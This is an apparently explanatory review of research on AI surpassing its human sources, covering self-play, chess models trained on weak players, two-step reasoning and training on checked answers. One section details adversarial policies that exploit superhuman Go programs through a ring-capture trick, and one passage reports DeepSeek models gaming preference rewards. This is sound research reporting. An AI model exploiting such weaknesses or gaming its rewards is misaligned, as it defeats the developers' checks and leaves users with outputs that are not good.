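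In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented the program as a step towards solving problems for which human knowledge is too expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI versus AI* that he thought the method would fail for language and robotics, where "there isn't a clear objective function". He was largely right about the method, though not about what AI would achieve. Language models became capable by imitating text and then learning from ratings and checked answers, and only more recently have some begun to set their own tasks, as a later section describes. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins very accurately, but it learned from shapes that people had already measured.

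### What self-play converges to

In a game of pure conflict between two players, whatever one gains the other loses. Let $A$ be a table of the first player's winnings for every pair of choices, and let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities with which the two players make their choices. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

$$\max_x \min_y\, x^{\top}Ay = \min_y \max_x\, x^{\top}Ay$$

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, even if the opponent knows $x$ and gives the best reply. The right side is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. Since the two are equal, each player has a strategy that secures this value whatever the other does. These strategies form an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing only their own.

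In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play each option at random a third of the time. This wins nothing extra from a person who always plays rock, but nobody can beat it in the long run. This guarantee requires no information about the opponent, so a program can prepare for the best human player without having seen a human game.

Some forms of self-play are guaranteed to approach an equilibrium. In fictitious play, each player chooses the best reply to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games the players' averages approach an equilibrium, though their latest strategies may not. A program that always trains to beat its most recent version could move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Every version would beat the one before it, so a developer who measured only that would wrongly conclude that the program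 was steadily improving.

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, although they used the latest strategy rather than an average. AlphaGo Zero trained against its best version so far and improved smoothly, without the cycles that earlier research had suggested. There was no proof that either system would reach an equilibrium, because Robinson's theorem assumes that each player finds the best reply, and a neural network in a game as large as Go only approximates it.

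The guarantee fails even in principle when a game has more than two players or when the players' interests partly coincide. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A program that trains only with copies of itself might settle on the left and never crash, then crash immediately in a country where people keep right, because it learned a different equilibrium from the one its new partners use.

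### Leagues of opponents and human data

StarCraft II, a real-time war game, is zero-sum when played by two players, but cycles among strategies are still a serious problem. An early attack can beat a player who invests in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and the investor can outgrow the defender. DeepMind's AlphaStar, from 2019, therefore trained in a league. Its main players had to do well against the whole league, including past versions. Other programs were trained only to find weaknesses, either in the current main players or in the league as a whole. They didn't have to play well in general, only to punish a specific mistake often enough that the main players learned to avoid it.

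AlphaStar also began by imitating human games, and statistics from those games continued to guide its strategy during later training. Random play would hardly ever discover a plan that takes ten minutes to produce an advantage. AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players but was not clearly better than the best professional.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, so the guarantee for two-player games doesn't apply. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained a program to play it without human data. The program became superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game its style of play was incompatible with that of programs first trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for superhuman results.

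Meta's later programs stayed closer to people. They maximised roughly

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u$ is the expected score of a strategy $\pi$, $\tau$ is a model that imitates human players, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the strategy departs from that model. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the program closer to human habits. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants and no negotiation, two versions scored higher on average than anyone else who had played more than two games. Another program, Cicero, also negotiated in ordinary English. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

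In Diplomacy, the program learned from human data which conventions the other players followed. It could not have learned them by playing against copies of itself, because the conventions come from how people play rather than from the rules. Most open-ended work resembles Diplomacy more than Go in this respect. A manager or a diplomat, for example, succeeds partly by predicting how particular people will react.

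### Attacks that beat superhuman Go programs

Go satisfies every condition for self-play, so Go programs should be the hardest to beat. When OpenAI showed its one-against-one Dota 2 program at a tournament in 2017, visitors played more than 1,000 games against it and found three ways to win. One was to lead a crowd of computer-controlled creatures around the map while the program's tower slowly fell. Go players had found no comparable weakness in the strongest Go programs.

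Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could also use KataGo's network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

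The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a closed ring of stones and then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and loses all the stones in it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, this worked in 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, although about 64 are enough for superhuman play. The attack could still succeed when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

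The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats every amateur, so the three form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. An equilibrium player would not lose to anyone in the long run. KataGo is therefore far from the equilibrium that self-play is supposed to approach, even though it is much better than people on average.

People can use the trick too. *Human games* records that a Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat KataGo while it searched 100,000 positions per move. The same attack worked on several other strong Go programs.

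KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions containing such rings. A later page of *Adversarial policies in Go* shows that by May 2023 KataGo beat the original attacker in 94% of games, even without search. But this defence worked mainly against the attacker it was designed for. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against this defence and two defences of their own.

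In one experiment, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network, which mainly compares neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suspected that the old network couldn't handle ring-shaped groups because it evaluated a group's safety from local information.

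| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

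The defences helped. The attack with the 81% success rate almost stopped working once the program searched eight times as many positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports a similar result for the December 2023 KataGo, with another attack's success rate falling from 65% to 27% as the search grew. But no defence held against every new attacker, and some attackers needed only about a twentieth of the computing power that went into the program they beat.

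Nearly all the successful attacks still used rings, with variations in size and shape. A beginner who has seen one ring captured can avoid the next, but the programs seemed to learn each variation separately. The 91% attack in the table was an exception, in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then could not recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

Since the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so it doesn't lose games for misjudging rings as safe. This fits the evidence, but they didn't test it directly, and they allow that a much deeper network or another design might solve the problem. They suggest training against a wider range of attacks or using methods that aim for an equilibrium more directly. Equilibrium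 methods have beaten professionals at poker and worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

In open-ended work, this weakness matters most where someone can gain by exploiting it, as in computer security or fraud. A program that designs bridges has no opponent trying to trigger its worst mistakes, so its average performance matters more.

### How far ahead the programs are, and what people learned from them

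In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one without relying on such a trick. The conditions strongly favoured Shin, as the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He received a two-stone handicap in each game and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), the handicap put Shin about 18 points ahead at the start of the last game, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo still won the first game from a similar start.

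The result suggests that the lead over the best human is limited, though it doesn't show that people have caught up, since Shin needed both the stones and the time. Go players used to say that a top professional would need about three stones to hold their own against a perfect player. If that is roughly right, even a perfect program could be only a few stones better, however long it trained. Any game with a best possible move in every position has a limit on how well it can be played. In Go that limit is well above human play, but a program's Elo rating against other programs can make the gap look larger than it is.

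The programs' games also contain ideas that were new to people. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, then began to play previously unknown variations more often. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long chains of captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons. AlphaZero found each of the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself, but it gave up pieces more readily than other programs for an advantage much later in the game. In shogi it sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, which players had considered dangerous.

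*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested whether experts could learn such ideas. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern as a concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn from examples of it and if it seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts and then saw AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better when they tried new positions based on the same concepts.

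The later positions were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them just by remembering the answers. Four people are too few to measure the effect, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. Still, players near the top of a game people have studied for centuries had something to learn from a program that had never seen a human game.

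## Controlled experiments: models trained on many weaker sources

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, whereas Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models only on games between fairly weak human players. They then tested whether any model played better than everyone it had copied, a result they call transcendence. Their experiment started a line of research in which the skill of every source is known, so a few brilliant examples hidden in the data can't explain why a model surpasses its sources.

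### Why exact copying is not enough

Suppose several experts answer the same questions and each answer earns a reward. Let $R(f)$ be the average reward that $f$ earns, where $f_1, \dots, f_k$ are the experts and $\hat{f}$ is the model trained on their answers. Transcendence means

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

This is Cunningham's strong standard, with a reward in place of the squared error.

Suppose also that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model with the lowest penalty then gives each answer the average of the probabilities the experts give it, so its reward is the average of theirs:

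$$R(\hat{f}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i)$$

A model that exactly copies a group of experts performs at their average, so it can't beat the best of them. If it copies three players equally, and they find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time.

A low temperature avoids this problem. Near zero, the model always gives the experts' most common answer, as if they had voted. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model transcends at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if these most common answers score higher on average than the best expert's answers.

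Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a chess position, and the rest split evenly among six worse moves, with 10% each. A model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it does so $0.4^2/(0.4^2 + 6 \times 0.1^2)$, or about 73%, of the time. Near zero, it almost always plays the best move, even though most of the players missed it.

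Suppose 45% of players in a position choose a tempting blunder, 40% find the best move, and 5% choose each of three other moves.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes: model plays the best move | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| Shared blunder: model plays the best move | 40% | 43% | 0% |
| Shared blunder: model plays the blunder | 45% | 55% | 100% |

Near zero, the model blunders every time, which is worse than copying the players exactly.

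The votes can all come from one person. If a player usually finds the best move but sometimes plays a random one, sampling from the model at a low temperature filters out the random moves. The model then consistently plays as well as the player does at their best, as in the argument from peak performance, but without a verifier to identify the player's best play. This works only if the player's most frequent choice is the right one.

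### Chess models trained on weak players

The training data came from about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time. The text included the moves and the result, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

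To rate a model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. If it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game. At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. The third model didn't surpass its best sources.

The researchers' explanation is that stronger players' mistakes vary less. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, which a vote can remove, but a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player by more than random mistakes. To check the explanation, the researchers measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. The variety fell as the rating cap rose. This supports the explanation only weakly, because there were only three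 sets of players and the common positions came mostly from openings and endgames.

They also analysed 100 games played by the model capped at 1000 to see where the improvement came from. Lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8% to 40.0%. The model chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. Most of the gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as one would expect if weak players lose mainly through occasional blunders that most others at their level would avoid.

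The proof doesn't fully cover this experiment because it assumes that every expert could have answered every question. After about move 15, most chess positions have never occurred before, so nobody has voted on them. The model has to treat similar positions alike, and the result suggests that voting still works under this condition.

Transcendence refutes the claim that an imitator can never outperform the people it imitates, but it is still far from superhuman play. The two successful models reached a rating of about 1500, which is what Lichess gives new players before their first game. To surpass all people in this way, a model would have to improve on the best players, and the third model's failure suggests that this gets harder as the sources get better. Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors is not evidence that a model could devise solutions a human expert could not.

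"Transcendence: Generative Models Can Outperform The Experts That Train Them" also tested language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and lower temperatures improved the answers. This shows that a low temperature can reduce errors outside chess too, but the paper didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training text, so we can't tell whether the models outperformed them.

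### Experts who know different things

The players in the chess experiment all practised the same skill, but people who write about the world mostly choose their own subjects. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to include this, and distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. In denoising, the model removes mistakes that differ from person to person, as in chess. In selection, it answers each question as the people who know that subject would. In generalisation, it combines what several people know to answer a question that none of them could. These correspond roughly to noise, specialisation and interpolation in Cunningham's list.

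Selection can work without a low temperature. Take two experts, $a$ and $b$. Let $r_x(f_a)$ be the reward for $a$'s answer to question $x$, and $g(a|x)$ the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. Abreu and colleagues prove that a model that copies the two exactly can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a) - r_x(f_b))\,(g(a|x) - g(b|x))\big] > 0$$

This means whoever is better on a question must also tend to write more about it. To beat $a$, the model must gain more from $b$'s answers where $b$ is better than it loses where $b$ is worse. To beat $b$, the same must hold with $a$ and $b$ swapped. Adding the two requirements gives the condition.

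For example, a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, and for a cryptographer the figures are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If each of them wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores $0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 30 = 78\%$. If they wrote equal amounts on both subjects, it scores 60%, as in the proof about exact copying. If each wrote 80% of the text on the other's subject, it scores 42%. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because no mixture of the two could beat the lawyer if the lawyer were better at everything.

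To test all three routes, Abreu and colleagues built a fictional world from a network of real facts in Wikidata, a public database. They had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so that no model could have been trained on these facts before. The network contained about 25,000 people, places and other things, and about 54,500 facts connecting them. The researchers then created simulated experts. Each knew part of the network and had false beliefs about other parts, with the right answer replaced by another of the same type, such as a different country. The experts wrote short paragraphs stating their beliefs, and the researchers trained a model on the paragraphs and asked it to complete true statements.

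In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, but the model got more than 80% right at a temperature of zero. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the correct answer, while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as a single expert. The researchers made the experts' errors independent, which is the best possible case for voting. People's misconceptions are often not independent.

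In the selection test, each expert knew 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another, and the facts they knew were concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts, the model became almost perfect, and it did better the more the experts kept to what they knew. But even the least disciplined experts in the test were five times as likely to write down a fact from an area they knew completely as one from an area they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about subjects on which the least informed people write the most.

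Generalisation was much harder. One expert might know that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. The model then had to name the head of government of the place where Glimmerhold died, which neither expert could do. To teach the model to answer such questions, the researchers included 80,000 examples in which a single expert knew both facts.

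| Method | Correct answers when no expert knew both facts |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Trained model, answering at once | 34% |
| Same, with the single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Trained model, writing down the intermediate step first | over 60% |

Writing down the step makes the task easier because it splits the question into two, each of which some expert could answer. The model then only has to select the right expert for each question.

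Abreu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why a model should learn to join facts. It could memorise every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and one general rule for joining them. Once the two-step answers outnumber the single facts, the second option takes less storage, not counting the rule itself. There were 80,000 two-step answers and only about 54,500 facts, yet the model that answered at once reached just 34% accuracy. Either the rule takes a lot of space for a model to represent, or training doesn't reliably find the most compact solution.

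Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples, but real experts can supply only a limited number of them, because each example has to lie within one person's knowledge. Every correct answer in the experiment's world follows from facts that some expert already knew, and the researchers note that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

### Joining facts learned separately

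The weak result for generalisation matters most for the argument from aggregated knowledge, which assumes that a model can combine two facts it has learned. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested this assumption with invented couples. In separate documents, a model learned that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. It also saw complete examples about 450 other couples, which showed the kind of question it would be asked. The researchers then asked it where Russ's spouse was born.

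The researchers tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on questions that required combining two facts learned separately. All four could recall the individual facts, and they answered well when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Training one model to store the first fact in its earlier layers and the second in its later ones didn't help, even though a model processes its layers in that order. The models could combine the facts without writing out the steps when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also succeeded about 20% of the time when only the first fact was invented and the second was real, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and the year that language was released.

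Balesni and colleagues suspect that a model represents Hay differently when Hay is the answer than when Hay is the subject of a question, so that after the first step it has Hay in a form it can output but can't use to look up a birthplace. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of something similar in small models trained from scratch on 40,000 symbolic facts and many combinations of them. These models could answer new two-step questions if the second fact had served as a second step during training, but always failed if they had seen that fact only on its own. The lower layers found the intermediate item, but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. When the researchers made the model pass its results through the same layers twice, accuracy on these questions rose to between 54% and 97%, depending on the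 model and the data. The failure is therefore at least partly due to the usual design of language models, rather than to anything inherent in learning from text.

Other training data helped less. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100,000 invented biographies. For some of the people, the text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of someone's friend without naming the friend. The best version of a small GPT-2 model scored 76% on two-step questions about these people, but no version scored above 2% on questions about people whose facts had only appeared singly. The researchers concluded that the model had learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to join facts. Without the added combinations, size made no difference in models of up to 774 million parameters,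 though even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

Much larger models do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Few documents would combine such facts, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

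| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 2025) | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance. The prompts for the two newer models included the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, which gave the models more room to compute but no extra information. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted every reply that showed reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

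*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar pattern in openly available models with their reasoning switched off. The tests used chains of real facts, keeping only those in which the model knew each fact. Three leading models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, joined two facts from memory 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time. When the prompt stated the facts, using invented names, all three models joined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time, but the best model joined six only 29% of the time.

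Models don't automatically join facts in the prompt either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens and gave them statements such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". When asked to choose Bob's birth year from three options, the best type of model was right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Most of this advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested were mostly far larger and had been trained on more than prediction. Either difference could explain why they did better.

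Most leading models now write out their reasoning, which largely removes the problem when a question specifies which facts to join. Every test described so far does this, but a scientist often has to notice that two facts belong together before there is a question to ask. A model that knew a million facts could form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to write out and check one by one, so it would need a way to identify promising pairs first. These experiments don't measure that ability. A later section looks at actual scientific cases.

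### Inferring something that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine information from its training data without being told what to combine. In one experiment, they trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance from "City 50337" to various known cities. These cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. No statement named the hidden city. Without writing out any reasoning, the trained model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, place it in France, and describe what people eat there.

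Other versions of the experiment also worked. A model trained only on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. A model trained on pairs of numbers such as 19 and 6 could output the rule connecting them, which was to divide by three and round down. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked less well than training on thousands. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on.

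Here, training combined evidence from many documents into a conclusion that none of them contained, much as a model might infer a law from Brahe's records. But the model already knew roughly where Paris is, so it only had to match the distances to a familiar place. Balesni and colleagues also found that models could combine new facts with older knowledge. The rules were simple enough for a person to find from the same data, and the model still failed to learn some of them.

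## Training experiments: rewarding checked answers

The chess models described earlier copied good and bad moves alike, and only a low temperature filtered out some of the bad ones. Training on checked answers uses a verifier to do the filtering. The literature calls it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and it repeats a short loop:

1. A developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests.
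2. The model writes several solutions to each problem, at a temperature high enough to make them differ.
3. The verifier marks each solution right or wrong.
4. Training makes the right solutions more likely and, in most versions, the wrong ones less likely.
5. The updated model writes the next batch of solutions.

The model can learn to solve problems without anyone showing it how. People usually still supply the problems and the correct answers, so it learns its own ways of reaching answers that somebody already knew.

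### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied an early form of this loop to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. One set of 9,741 five-choice questions tested everyday knowledge, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out. The prompt contained ten worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to right answers, trained the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the next round of reasoning.

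They found that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a failed problem adds nothing to the training data. They therefore told the model the right answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained the model on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. The final model scored 72.5%. The same starting model scored about 37% when given only worked examples and 60% when trained to answer directly. A model 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. People score about 89%.

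*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a much larger experiment. The researchers suspected that human examples of reasoning limit a model to human ways of thinking, so they used none at this stage. They trained a base model with 671 billion parameters by reward alone, which produced R1-Zero. Half the reward was for a right answer and half for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

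R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each question, and training compared each solution with the rest of its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes a solution more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Other parts of the formula stop the model from changing too much at once. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

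| Right solutions out of 16 | Advantage of each right solution | Advantage of each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to discourage |

If only one of the 16 solutions is correct, it therefore gets almost four times the weight of a correct solution to a problem the model solves half the time. If all 16 fail or all succeed, every reward equals the average, so the group has no effect.

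The model wrote about 5.3 million solutions over 10,400 training steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are well above the average contestant's, which meets Cunningham's weak standard, but this comparison leaves out the best contestants.

R1-Zero's solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it wasn't rewarded for length. It increasingly went back over its steps and tried alternatives, and at one point in training it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. R1-Zero started with more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did, because its base model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning from the internet.

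R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, R1, the researchers first trained on a few thousand readable examples and later added rewards based on human preferences for tasks such as writing. They used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer training on them the model tended to find outputs that scored well without being good. Rewards based on an answer key are much harder to exploit in this way.

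Checking only final answers doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the answer. On 19 of the 40, the reasoning affected the answer less after training than before. Where it had almost no effect, training the model to answer immediately worked about as well. Longer reasoning alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to reason better. First training the model on a small set of good examples largely fixed the problem.

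### Rare successes and pass@k

The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time. The chance of at least one success is $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99%, in 256 attempts, and about 28% in a training group of 16. When a group includes a success, training gives that solution the large push shown in the table. If this raises the success rate to 4%, then 48% of groups include a success, so improvement speeds up once it has begun.

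The method aggregates peak performance by training the model to usually give the right answers it had found only once in fifty attempts. Sampling at a low temperature couldn't achieve this, because it favors the model's most common answer, which may well be wrong here. A verifier rewards a right answer however rare it is.

If the model's success rate on a problem is zero, there is nothing to reward, however many solutions it writes. A rate of one in a million is almost as bad, since only about one group of solutions in 60,000 would contain a success. Whether the method can take a model beyond what it could already do therefore depends on what happens to problems whose success rate starts at or near zero.

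### Does training add ability or concentrate it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on checked answers, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For mathematics they used base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They also tested programming and problems with pictures. In all three areas, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

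The researchers followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
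| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On new problems, the model's success rate at the first attempt almost tripled. But the base model could already solve 69% of them in 256 attempts (a measure called pass@256), and the trained model could solve fewer. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes the model more efficient at finding solutions it already had, and that it loses some rare ones in the process. They tried six versions of the training algorithm, and pass@256 on the new problems was between 67.0% and 69.7% for all of them, so the choice of algorithm made little difference.

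Other comparisons support them. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. For two AIME problems, the researchers also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found them quite typical of its own output. By contrast, a model of the same size trained to imitate solutions from the much stronger R1 beat its base model however many attempts the two were given.

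Yue and colleagues suggest an explanation for the difference from Go. A Go program chooses among a few hundred moves, so it can start with random play and still find good ones. Because random text almost never solves a mathematics problem, a language model needs its earlier training to produce anything worth rewarding, but that training also restricts what it tries.

Lucky guesses make the base models look somewhat better than they are. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can reach one by faulty reasoning. The researchers read the solutions to the problems that the base model solved least often and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school-level problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. But one AIME solution that the paper prints as correct contains two mistakes that cancel out. In a question about what the residents of a town own, it counts 1,924 possessions instead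 of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and still reaches the right answer, 73.

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper, also suggests that some of the gains come from abilities the model already had. Training a Qwen model specialised in mathematics with random rewards raised its score on a standard test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can only have brought out something already present. Models from other families hardly improved this way, which is a reason for caution about the whole debate, since so many of its experiments use Qwen models.

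Studies of models' internal activity have so far found evidence for both sides. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed which outputs a model favored in arithmetic but not how it represented reasoning errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no detectable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interpreted them as new reasoning behavior. The two results are compatible, because training could change how a model approaches a problem without changing how it represents reasoning errors.

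### Longer training, and training on the problems a model fails

Average pass@256 might have declined even while the model learned to solve some problems for the first time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so further training on the problem can hardly raise it. But the training still makes the model's solutions more alike, which can lower pass@256 on other problems.

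The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 rounds through a set of mathematics problems. By the end, it was solving 64% of them at least seven times out of eight, so most of the training was on problems it had nearly mastered. On two harder tests, the last 15 rounds raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

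In another run, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. Since every attempt was wrong, training could only make those wrong solutions less likely, which made other solutions more likely, including rare correct ones. The formula used to train R1-Zero would have ignored these problems, so its failure to learn from them is partly due to the choice of formula.

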